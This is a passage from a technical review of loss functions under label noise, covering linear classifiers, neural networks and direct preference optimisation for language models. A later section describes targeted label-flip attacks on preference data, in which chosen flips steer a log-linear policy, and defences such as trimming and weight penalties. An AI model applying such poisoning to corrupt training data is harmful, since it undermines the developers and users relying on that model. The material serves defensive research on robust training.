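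The table compares this calculation with the general lower bounds, which leave out constant factors. The last column uses the two-dimensional distributions from the proof. For the heavy-tailed inputs, the density falls as the distance raised to the power -(2 + s), where s is greater than 2.

| Inputs | Lower bound for convex losses | At opt = 1% | At opt = 0.01% | Unhinged loss at opt = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
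| Gaussian | opt · √log(1/opt) | 2.1% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Log-concave | opt · log(1/opt) | 4.6% | 0.09% | 3.3% |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 3 | opt^(1 - 1/s) | 4.6% | 0.22% | 6.3% |

On Gaussian inputs, the gap is only a factor of two or three at these values of opt, which is smaller than the unknown constant in the sigmoid guarantee. The gap matters more for heavy-tailed inputs, where the bound approaches the square root of opt as s approaches 2. When opt is 1%, that limit is 10%.

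Later work shows that convex losses can come within logarithmic factors of the sigmoid's guarantee on well-behaved inputs. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) presents what it describes as the first proof that gradient descent on convex losses can learn linear classifiers under adversarial label noise. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (2022) establishes that the log loss's worst-case error on well-behaved inputs is of order √opt. One additional convex step with the hinge loss reduces this to opt times logarithmic factors. The log loss alone achieves the same if the density also meets a smoothness condition.

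### When the hinge loss survives chosen flips

In *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, Talwar (2020) set out to explain why support vector machines often cope well with bad labels in practice. He assumes the inputs have length at most 1 and that a linear classifier gets all the clean examples right with margin γ. He limits the weight vector to length at most 1/γ.

His main condition, the dense pancake condition, is that most examples have enough neighbours. For a given direction, an example's value is the projection of its input onto that direction, multiplied by its correct label. The "pancake" around an example contains all the examples whose values are within τ of its own. In the input space, each class's part of the pancake is a thin slab at right angles to the direction. A pancake is dense if it contains at least a share ρ of the clean data. The condition requires that,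 in every direction, all but a small share β of the examples have a dense pancake.

If τ is at most γ/2, the hinge loss has a clean error of at most β whenever

(1 - η) · ρ · √(γ² - τ²) · n > S.

Here n is the number of training examples, and S is the greatest length that the sum of y·x can have over any subset of the corrupted examples. The proof compares the pulls of the examples on the weight vector:

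1. Suppose that the trained classifier misclassifies a clean example that has a dense pancake. The example's margin is then at most zero, and every clean example in its pancake has a margin of at most 1/2.
2. The hinge loss has its full slope at such margins. Each of these neighbours therefore pulls the weights towards the correct classifier with a strength of at least √(γ² - τ²).
3. The other clean examples never pull the opposite way.
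4. The corrupted examples pull back with a total strength of at most S.
5. If the neighbours' pull exceeds S, the pulls can't cancel, so the classifier isn't at the minimum after all.

The argument holds even if the total loss is large. Many examples can have a large hinge loss, as long as their pulls on the classifier don't add up in a harmful direction.

In high dimensions, flipped labels have a limited combined effect in any one direction. An input of length 1 typically has a projection of only about 1/√d on a given direction, and an adversary who can change only labels can't change that projection. Together, the flipped examples pull with a strength of roughly ηn/√d, while the clean neighbours pull with a strength of about ργn. If γ is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, the dimension cancels out and the tolerated η is a constant. Talwar proves this for a fixed number of log-concave clusters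 centred near the origin, with γ at least of order log(1/β)/√d.

He doesn't give a value for the constant, but the inequality can be checked on a specific case. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each class is a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. The centres lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each 0.1 away from it, and the clouds are cut off so that no example is closer to the boundary than 0.06. Then γ = 0.06, and τ can be 0.03. In any direction, at least 99% of the examples have 66% of the data in their pancakes.

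If an adversary flips 20% of the labels, at least 46% of the data remain as clean neighbours of the example in question, even if every flip hits a neighbour. Their pull, divided by the total number of training examples, is at least 0.024. The flipped examples' pull, divided by the same total, is at most 0.023, of which 0.020 comes from the position of the centres and 0.003 from choosing examples that lie far out in the same direction. With a large enough sample, the hinge loss therefore keeps a clean accuracy of at least 99%, whichever labels the adversary flips.

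The proof covers any loss whose slope is at least 1 in absolute value at all margins up to 1/2, is bounded, and is zero at margins above 1. Some nonconvex losses qualify, but the ramp loss doesn't, because it is flat at margins below -1. If a clean example and its neighbours have margins of -2, they contribute nothing to the gradient of the ramp loss, and step 2 fails.

### Why the results do not conflict

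Well-behaved inputs have a positive density at the boundary, so turning the boundary by 3 degrees misclassifies 1.7% of them. If there were no clean inputs within 3 degrees of the boundary, the same turn would misclassify none of them. Talwar assumes such a gap, while Diakonikolas and colleagues use a definition that rules it out.

A gap alone isn't enough, as Long and Servedio's four examples show. At γ = 0.1, Talwar's inequality guarantees that the two middle examples are classified correctly up to a uniform noise rate of about 13%, and the hinge loss fails at about 16%. The far example has an input ten times as long as the separation, so its flipped copies make S large.

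Without an assumption about neighbours, the tolerated rate is much lower. Talwar cites a 2011 result by Long and Servedio that, in the worst case, a convex loss tolerates a corruption rate of at most order εγ, where ε is the target error. He also cites a 2012 proof that the hinge loss comes close to this limit. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.06, the limit is 0.06%, ignoring constants, compared with 20% for the two clouds.

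No loss can protect a small, isolated group of examples. Suppose 2% of the data form a remote cluster and the adversary can flip 1% of all labels. If it flips half of the cluster's labels, the training data look the same whichever label was correct, so any method will have a clean error of at least 1% in one of the two cases. Li (2026) proves a similar limit for an adversary who can replace whole examples in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*. For some mixtures of well-separated log-concave clusters, no algorithm can guarantee a clean error below η/(2(1 - η)), or 5.6% at η = 10%. These mixtures contain small clusters, so they violate the dense pancake condition.

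### When the adversary can change inputs too

Under malicious noise, the adversary supplies both the inputs and the labels of a share η of the training examples. It can point all these inputs in the same direction, so their pulls add up fully. For the two clouds above, the tolerated rate falls from 20% to about 3%. In general, Talwar's analysis then gives a tolerated rate of order γρ, which shrinks as the classes get closer together.

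Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, removes the dependence on γ by reweighting the hinge loss. His algorithm has three steps:

1. Discard examples with unusually long inputs.
2. Give each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted variance in every direction is no larger than clean data would produce. The total weight must stay close to the number of examples.
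3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss.

If the corrupted inputs all point in the same direction, the variance in that direction rises and the second step must reduce some of the weights. This cuts the corrupted examples' greatest possible pull from about ηn to about √η · n/√d, which is a tenfold reduction at η = 1% and d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

The theorem allows a corruption rate of at most 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion. Shen made little effort to improve this constant, but acknowledges that the approach can't bring it close to one half. For 10,000 features, a 1% target error and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem also requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples and a separation of 0.85 when each cluster's standard deviation is capped at 0.01 in every direction. The advance is that the tolerated rate no longer depends on γ, although for label flips alone, Talwar's theorem already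 provides a constant rate without reweighting.

Li explains that this method tolerates so little corruption because its weights respond only to variance, so an adversary can hide bad examples among genuine ones far from the centre. At η = 1%, it can place them ten standard deviations out. Their squared distances then contribute 0.01 × 10² = 1, the same as the normal variance, but they pull ten times as hard as the same number of examples at one standard deviation. A test based on fourth powers would detect them, because they would contribute 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100. However, higher powers take more computing time, and the corruption rate that Li can prove is tolerable never exceeds a quarter of the pancake density ρ. These limits apply only to methods that rely solely on such averages.

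Li also explains why Shen needs more separation for a smaller target error. This requirement is awkward because users can choose the target error but not how well separated their data are. Only testing higher powers can relax the requirement within this family of methods.

Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extend the approach to classifiers that depend on only a few of the features. They add a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The number of examples needed then grows with the square of the number of relevant features and only logarithmically with the total number of features. They note that a simpler version of the algorithm handles a constant rate of label flips.

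*Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) allows any number of classes k. Its adversary is stronger, because it sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. The algorithm groups the inputs into clusters, discards every example whose label differs from the majority in its cluster, and minimises a multiclass hinge loss on the rest. If the adversary only flips labels, the majority step probably provides most of the protection, since it removes every flip in a pure cluster where most labels are correct. The clusters must be very far apart, though. For two classes and a 1% target error, log-concave clusters must lie about 35 standard deviations from the boundary.

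| Work | What the adversary can do | Main assumptions | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talwar | flip labels | separation, a few log-concave clusters | a constant, not specified |
| Talwar | replace examples | separation, dense pancakes | order γρ |
| Shen | replace examples | separation, up to 64 log-concave clusters | 2⁻³² |
| Zeng and Shen | replace examples | the same, with few relevant features | 2⁻²⁸ |
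| Adhikari and Zeng | replace examples after seeing the sample | larger separation, clusters of bounded variance | 1/(4096k²), or 0.006% for two classes |

The tiny rates come from the proofs and aren't necessarily the rates at which the methods fail. In the two-cloud example, putting the numbers directly into Talwar's inequality gave a rate of 20% for label flips.

### The breakdown point of a truncated-loss machine

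The best-known guarantee of this type for truncated losses concerns the breakdown point. Kanamori and colleagues calculate it exactly for a method related to the ramp-loss machine. The method sets aside a fixed share μ of the training examples, those with the lowest margins, and applies the hinge loss to the rest. It also learns the margin at which the hinge loss reaches zero, and a parameter ν ensures that at least a share ν - μ of the examples are support vectors.

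Let r be the share of the smaller class in the clean data. With a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian, the breakdown point equals μ if μ is below r/2 and

ν - μ ≤ 2(r - 2μ).

The trained function then stays bounded even if an adversary replaces any share μ of the examples, including their inputs. If the inequality fails, replacing a smaller share is enough to make the function grow without limit.

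The condition comes from counting examples. In training, the weights of the examples in each class must add up to (ν - μ)/2, and each example can have a weight of at most 1/n. In the worst case, the adversary replaces a share μ of the data, all from the smaller class, and the machine sets aside another share μ of genuine examples from that class. The remaining genuine examples in the class, a share r - 2μ of the data, must then account for the full (ν - μ)/2 on their own.

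With balanced classes, a machine that sets aside 10% of the data can have ν up to 0.7. If it sets aside 20%, the limit falls to 0.4, and no setting gives a breakdown point of 25% or more. If the smaller class is a fifth of the data, the breakdown point must be below 10%. With an unbounded kernel such as the linear one, the proof of the full guarantee also requires ν - μ to exceed 2μ, because the offset is harder to control.

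Kanamori and colleagues checked the inequality on 200 points arranged in two spirals, replacing some positive examples with random outliers. When the settings violated the inequality, the trained function became very large and the worst test error over 30 runs was close to 50%.

However, a breakdown point of 20% doesn't guarantee any particular clean accuracy when an adversary flips 20% of the labels, because a bounded function can still make wrong predictions. At a fixed C, the penalty on the weights keeps even an ordinary support vector machine's function bounded, whatever the labels. The theorem also assumes that the solver finds the global minimum, but the algorithm Kanamori and colleagues use, a relative of the concave-convex procedure, guarantees only a stationary point.

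## Do the results carry over to neural networks and preference training?

A large neural network can fit every training label, including the flipped ones, and its training loss is then close to zero under the hinge, ramp and log losses alike. Reaching the global minimum can therefore be worse than missing it, whereas for a linear classifier, missing it is a failure of the solver. Since the minimum can't be used to tell which loss is better, the comparison depends on what the network has learned by the time training stops.

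### Networks learn the correct labels first

Networks can memorise an entire data set even when its labels are random, but they don't fit all labels at the same speed. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which networks first learned simple patterns from correctly labelled examples and later fitted the wrong labels. In a run described in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), the network learned for about 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and performed best between epochs 20 and 40. It then memorised flipped labels until epoch 100, which lowered its test accuracy. Cutting the learning rate at epoch 75 let it memorise many more flipped labels.

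*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a linear model with many features goes through the same stages, with correct labels dominating the gradient at first and wrong labels later.

A calculation with the log loss illustrates this. Suppose 1,000 similar examples get about the same score, and 200 of them have flipped labels. The slope of the log loss at margin m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is how strongly an example pulls on the score. At a score of zero, every example pulls with strength 0.5, so the correct labels pull with a total strength of 400 and the flipped ones with 100. When the margin on the correct labels reaches about 1.4, each flipped label pulls four times as hard as a correct one, so both totals are 160. A model that has to give all these examples the same score stops there, with every prediction correct. A network can go on to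 use the details of individual examples, and the flipped ones pull hardest.

Under a symmetric loss, the slopes at m and -m are equal. A flipped example therefore never produces a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one with the same score, and the correct labels keep their four-to-one advantage. Memorising every label still gives the lowest training loss, but the gradients towards that solution are weaker.

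Stopping early is an obvious remedy, but it can be hard to know when to stop. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) points to epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that networks memorise human labelling mistakes more readily than synthetic flips at the same noise rate, so experiments with synthetic flips may understate the problem.

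### Symmetry with more than two classes

A network for k classes usually ends in a softmax, which turns its scores into k probabilities that add up to 1. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a multiclass loss symmetric if its values for the k possible labels always add up to the same constant K, whatever the network's output. If a label flips with probability η and each wrong class is equally likely, then

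noisy risk = (1 - ηk/(k - 1)) · clean risk + ηK/(k - 1).

With two classes, this is the formula for binary labels. With ten classes, the multiplier is positive at noise rates below 90%, because the correct label is still more common than any particular wrong one.

The cross-entropy loss isn't symmetric. It is -log p, where p is the probability given to the observed label. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 1 - p, up to a constant factor. The values of 1 - p for the k labels always add up to k - 1, so MAE is symmetric. With two classes, 1 - p is the sigmoid loss.

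Ghosh and colleagues also cover class-conditional noise, provided some classifier has zero loss on clean labels and the loss function is suitably bounded, as the MAE is. Within every class, the correct label must also be more probable than any single wrong label. For example, 60% of a class's labels can be wrong if the errors are split evenly between two other classes.

### Why bounded losses can learn too slowly

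The MAE's weakness appears even with clean labels. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The best test accuracy with the MAE was 38.3% in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

They proposed a compromise, the generalised cross-entropy loss (1 - p^q)/q. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero and equals the MAE at q = 1. The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to the observed label's score.

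| Probability p | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When a trained network gives a flipped label a probability of 0.01, that label has almost no effect on training with the MAE. But an untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01, including the correct ones. The MAE depends only on this probability, so correct labels the network hasn't learned yet also have almost no effect.

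Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that is flat for every p below a threshold, which they set at 0.5. This would exclude most of the data early in training, so they alternated between choosing which examples to keep and training on them, much as the concave-convex procedure does for the ramp loss.

### How the losses compare in 2026

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that subtracting a loss's average over all labels makes the loss symmetric. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives a multiclass unhinged loss, which is the average of all the scores minus the observed label's score. As in the binary case, it is essentially the only convex symmetric loss among those that treat all classes alike and never increase as the observed label's score rises. The paper's α-MAE combines the unhinged loss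 with the MAE. Because the unhinged loss has no minimum, Lemire Paquin et al. rescale each vector of scores to a fixed length.

The table gives their test accuracies under uniform noise, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-10 is a similar set of photographs with ten classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% flips | 80% flips | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% flips | 80% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 32.6% | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% |
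| Generalised | 93.5% | 74.3% | 39.9% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 21.5% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 47.9% | 16.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 50.5% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 21.0% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |

Networks trained with the MAE resist flips well on CIFAR-10 but barely learn on CIFAR-100. The unhinged loss largely avoids this problem because its slope doesn't shrink when p is small. It is convex in the scores and still far more resistant to flips than cross-entropy, so the resistance doesn't come from nonconvexity. Convexity also loses its main advantage here, because the scores are a complicated function of the network's weights, which makes the training problem nonconvex whichever loss one chooses.

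The training schedule can matter as much as the loss. These results come from training with a learning rate that falls gradually. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept it constant for 95% of training on CIFAR-100, accuracy with the generalised loss at 80% noise rose from 21.5% to 38.5%. Under 40% class-conditional noise, accuracy with α-MAE rose from 42.0%, below cross-entropy's 45.5%, to 65.0%.

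Comparisons between studies are just as sensitive. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) also tested on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. The generalised loss beat cross-entropy by 24 points (82.3% to 58.1%), whereas its lead in the table above is less than five points. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the penalty on large weights separately for each loss, which may have helped cross-entropy. The narrow range of C in the 2014 experiments raised the same doubt about the hinge loss.

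Hu and Ma also found that the generalised loss overfits late in training, and its accuracy levels off or falls in several noise settings. One of their own losses reached 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels and 64.6% with 40% uniform noise, compared with 71.4% and 40.0% for cross-entropy. So on this benchmark, a robust loss no longer has to be less accurate on clean labels. But the best earlier loss in their comparison had already reached 64.5% with 40% noise.

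Much of this recent work relaxes the symmetry condition. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) calls it too strict and hard to optimise. Hu and Ma require only that when one label is more common than any other at an input, predicting that label with certainty gives the lowest expected loss. The hinge loss nearly meets this requirement but can still fail with linear classifiers, so the weaker condition is useful mainly for flexible models.

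### What a flipped preference does

Developers often train language models on human preferences. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a flipped label swaps the preferred and the rejected answer. One approach first trains a reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its margin is

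m = β · [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) - log(π(b)/π₀(b))],

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Standard DPO minimises the log loss of this margin, so a flip replaces m with -m, as in binary classification. The increase in the loss is

log(1 + eᵐ) - log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = m.

A flip thus raises the loss by the margin m, or lowers it by |m| if m is negative. At a margin of 5, the loss goes from 0.007 to 5.007, and at 0.1 it goes from 0.644 to 0.744. The gradient of the loss changes by the gradient of m, so a flip shifts it as much for a confident pair as for a doubtful one if the weights affect both margins equally strongly. The table compares the change in slope with respect to m for four losses.

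| Loss | Change at m = 0.1 | Change at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 2 | 1 |
| Ramp | 2 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses protect against flipped labels on pairs where the model is confident, but DPO usually starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero. With β = 0.1, a margin reaches 1 only after training has changed the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The bounded losses therefore offer little protection early in training, although a factor that large is less extreme than it sounds for answers hundreds of words long.

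### Symmetric losses on noisy preferences

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces DPO's log loss with a symmetric one. It also shows that class-conditional noise, in which the two labels flip at different rates, requires no reweighting when the data are preferences. The order of the two answers in a pair is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses both the label and the score. Unequal flip rates therefore have the same effect on the risk as uniform noise at their average, weighted by how common each label is. For example, if 80% of pairs favour the first answer and their labels never flip, while the labels of the other 20% flip half of the time, the equivalent uniform rate is 10%.

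The main theorem states that the minimiser of a symmetric loss ranks answers correctly despite such noise, so the resulting policy improves on the reference model. It assumes unlimited data covering every pair of answers and a reward function that can take any form. Under these assumptions, the same conclusion holds for the log loss, because the better answer still wins more often when labels are flipped at a uniform rate below one half. The evidence for preferring symmetric losses is therefore mostly experimental.

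In one of these, a convolutional network was trained on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to predict which digit in a pair was larger. The third column gives the accuracy expected from a classifier that is right 89.4% of the time if each of its predictions were reversed with probability equal to the noise rate.

| Labels flipped | Hinge | Hinge with predictions reversed | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
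| 0% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 73.6% | 86.8% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 82.2% |
| 40% | 57.6% | 57.9% | 70.8% |

The hinge loss results closely match the third column, as one would expect if the network had memorised its labels and repeated their errors on similar inputs. The log loss did about as badly. The ramp loss avoided much of this error over the same 100 epochs. It did better even without added flips, perhaps because the labels came from a random preference model that sometimes favours the smaller digit.

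The gains were smaller when Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B, a small language model, for one epoch on 20,000 pairs. Another language model judged how often the trained model's answers were more helpful than a reference answer.

| Loss | Anthropic HH, no flips | 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Corrected log loss | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
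| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Standard DPO lost only about five points when 40% of the pairs were flipped, possibly because one epoch leaves little time to memorise the flipped pairs. The sigmoid loss was ahead by 2.5 and 5.2 points at that rate, but about half of each lead was there without added flips. On the Anthropic data, the ramp loss did no better than DPO with 40% flipped. The significance tests used ten random seeds for generating answers, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

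The theory also assumes that the probability of a flip doesn't depend on the pair of answers. Nishimori and colleagues concede that annotators are more likely to confuse two similar answers than two very different ones.

### Defending preferences against chosen flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) studies log-linear policies, whose scores are a linear function of fixed features. For these policies, flipping a pair adds the same vector to the gradient throughout training, equal to β times the difference between the two answers' features. An attacker can therefore add up these vectors in advance and choose flips that make a target policy nearly stationary.

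The length of that vector is the same whichever answer is labelled as preferred, so a defender can compute it from data that may contain flips. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the longest vectors, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but reduces their weights. Neither method is designed to identify the flipped pairs.

The guarantee limits how far the result of training on the attacked data can be from the result of DPO on the full clean data, whichever K labels the attacker flips. It assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region and that the pairs left after trimming vary in every direction in which training moves the weights. The limit accounts for both the clean information lost to trimming and the flipped labels that remain.

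But the explicit bound doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. If every vector has length s and K is 30% of the data, the bound on the gradient error with trimming is about 1.03s, while the same reasoning gives plain DPO a bound of 0.3s.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a Reddit data set, with 30% of the pairs flipped. They trained a linear layer with 384 weights on top of a frozen text-embedding model. The table gives the KL divergence of each method's policy from the policy that plain DPO learns on clean data. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, so lower is better. The penalty in the second and fourth rows keeps the weights near those of the reference policy.

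| Method | No flips | Random | Longest vectors | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Corrected log loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

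Trim-K's best result comes from an attack that flips exactly the pairs Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did worse than plain DPO. The penalty provided most of the protection there, and trimming reduced the remaining divergence by another 9%. WDPO, a method designed for shifts in the data, did slightly better. However, both the penalty and WDPO move the policy away from the clean one even when no labels are flipped.

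The corrected log loss, which was given the true flip rate, was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Its derivation assumes that flips are independent of the pairs, and the attacker violates this assumption.

DR-DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. At the setting in this experiment, it minimises -log of the average of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which has the same minimisers as the average sigmoid loss. So the comparison does include a symmetric loss, and the targeted attack affected it far more than it affected plain DPO. All margins start at zero, so coordinated flips have their full influence from the start. If they outweigh the correct pairs that contradict them early in training, those pairs get negative margins and lose influence, as the correct examples did when training with the ramp loss started from a bad classifier. The random-flip figure is harder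 to explain, because under the symmetry theorem such flips shouldn't move the minimum.

Further tests used 6,000 pairs from each of three data sets. With 20% or 30% targeted flips, the penalised methods stayed closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did, but combining trimming with the penalty gave little further benefit. With 5% flips, the penalty did more harm than the attack.

### What still holds outside linear classifiers

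Random flips cancel out under a symmetric loss for any model, and the digit experiment shows a large benefit in a network. But the hinge loss fails in the network for a different reason than in a linear classifier, where its minimum can be wrong even with unlimited data. The network overfits by memorising its labels, so more data, earlier stopping or stronger regularisation may help even with the same loss.

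Chosen flips also have a larger effect than random flips in preference training. At the same 30% flip rate, the targeted attack moved plain DPO seven times as far in KL divergence as random flips did.

The guarantees against chosen flips don't carry over directly to neural networks. In a network, the gradient shift from a flip depends on the current weights, so a ranking of pairs computed before training can go out of date. Yang and colleagues tested a network with eight hidden units on frozen features, again with 30% targeted flips. The divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming, and 0.106 when they also recomputed the ranking every 500 steps. They did not train a full language model on chosen flips. Nishimori and colleagues did train a full language model, but they flipped its labels only at random. Neither study therefore tested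 whether a ramp or sigmoid loss would protect such a model from an attacker.

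## What can experiments with random flips show about robustness?

Most of the experimental evidence for truncated losses comes from studies that flip labels at random and compare accuracies. These experiments are easy to run, but small differences in procedure change what the results mean. The most important difference is whether the researcher also flipped the test labels.

### Flipped test labels

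The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes accuracy on unseen examples with clean labels as the typical measure of robustness. Researchers can measure this by splitting the data first and then flipping only the training labels. If they flip labels before splitting the data or running cross-validation, the test set will have about the same share of wrong labels as the training set.

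The earlier formula for measured error rates also holds for accuracy. If a classifier has clean accuracy a and test labels flip at rate η, its expected score is

η + (1 - 2η)a.

When test labels are flipped at random with probability η = 0.1, a classifier that predicts the true label 97% of the time has a measured accuracy of 87.6%, even if training on flipped labels did it no harm.

The score also falls further for more accurate classifiers. The drop is η(2a - 1), so at η = 0.2 a 97% classifier loses 18.8 points, a 70% classifier loses 8, and random guessing loses nothing. Judging robustness by the size of the drop therefore favours the less accurate method.

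### Checking a recent experiment

Yang and colleagues tested their hybrid truncated loss and five other losses on two small data sets, breast-cancer and australian. They flipped up to 10% of the labels in each class and averaged the results over five-fold cross-validation. They don't say whether the test folds contained flipped labels. The table compares their hinge-loss figures with values from the formula, which assume that the test labels were flipped at the same rate and that the classifier kept its original clean accuracy.

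| Labels flipped | Breast-cancer, reported | Breast-cancer, formula | Australian, reported | Australian, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.92% | 96.92% | 85.51% | 85.51% |
| 2% | 95.17% | 95.04% | 84.78% | 84.09% |
| 4% | 92.98% | 93.17% | 83.33% | 82.67% |
| 6% | 91.66% | 91.29% | 82.03% | 81.25% |
| 8% | 89.16% | 89.41% | 80.00% | 79.83% |
| 10% | 87.26% | 87.54% | 78.55% | 78.41% |

Every reported figure is within 0.8 points of the formula's value. Solving the formula for *a* at 10% noise gives clean accuracies of 96.6% and 85.7%, almost the same as without flips, so the hinge loss may have lost almost no accuracy.

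The claim that the test folds contained flipped labels is an inference, but two other results support it. On the australian dataset, the hinge loss, the pinball loss (a convex variant of the hinge) and the ramp loss have identical accuracies at all six noise rates. If the test labels were clean, the accuracy of three different classifiers would have had to fall by exactly the same amount each time. More likely, all three made the same predictions at every noise rate and the test labels changed.

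The second result comes from *Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss*, which used the same data set. Flipping 25% of the training labels lowered the accuracy of a linear hinge-loss machine from 85.9% to 85.8%. If 25% of the test labels had also been flipped, it would have scored about 68%. The two studies tuned their machines differently, but flipping 10% of the training labels is unlikely to lower accuracy by seven points when flipping 25% lowers it by only 0.1.

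*Support Vector Machine Classifier via L0/1 Soft-Margin Loss* (2019), which introduced the solver framework that Yang and colleagues build on, shows the pattern when the procedure is known. In its synthetic experiment, the labels flip before the data are divided evenly into training and test sets. At 20% noise, the accuracy of the 0-1 loss fell from 97.16% to 78.30%, the same value the formula gives. The paper states that both training and test labels flip in its experiments on real data. A follow-up, *Nonlinear Kernel Support Vector Machine with 0-1 Soft Margin Loss* (2022), describes flipping labels in the original data sets and then repeating ten-fold cross-validation, which would also put flips in the test folds. All seven machines it compared had roughly equal accuracies.

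Such experiments can still compare losses, because uniform noise preserves the expected ranking. But the differences in the 2026 paper are small. At 10% noise, the hybrid loss was ahead of the hinge loss by 1.0 point on breast-cancer (seven of 683 examples) and by 0.3 points on australian (two of 690). Before any labels were flipped, its lead on australian was four examples. The 0-1 loss was ahead of the hybrid loss on breast-cancer at 4% noise, and least squares was ahead of it on australian at 2%, although Yang and colleagues write that the hybrid loss had the highest accuracy throughout.

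The finding about support vectors doesn't depend on the test labels. With 10% label noise on the breast-cancer dataset, the classifier had 16 support vectors when trained with the hybrid loss and 265 when trained with the hinge loss.

### Choosing settings with noisy labels

Even with a clean test set, a researcher has to choose the penalty parameter C and any other settings. In practice, the only labels available for this are usually as noisy as the training labels. Uniform noise also preserves the expected ranking of classifiers here, but it narrows the gaps between them, so detecting those gaps takes more data.

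Suppose two classifiers disagree on 6% of inputs, and one is right on two thirds of those, making it 2 points more accurate overall. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them matches the validation label, whether or not that label has flipped. Flips therefore change which classifier matches some labels, but leave the number of disagreements unchanged. The expected accuracy gap is multiplied by 1 - 2η while the random variation stays almost the same, so the number of examples needed to detect the gap grows as 1/(1 - 2η)². The last column of the table gives the number at which the gap is twice its standard error.

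| Validation labels flipped | Expected gap | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | 600 |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 930 |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 1,700 |
| 30% | 0.8 points | 3,700 |
| 40% | 0.4 points | 15,000 |

At 40% noise, the comparison takes 25 times as much data as it does with clean labels.

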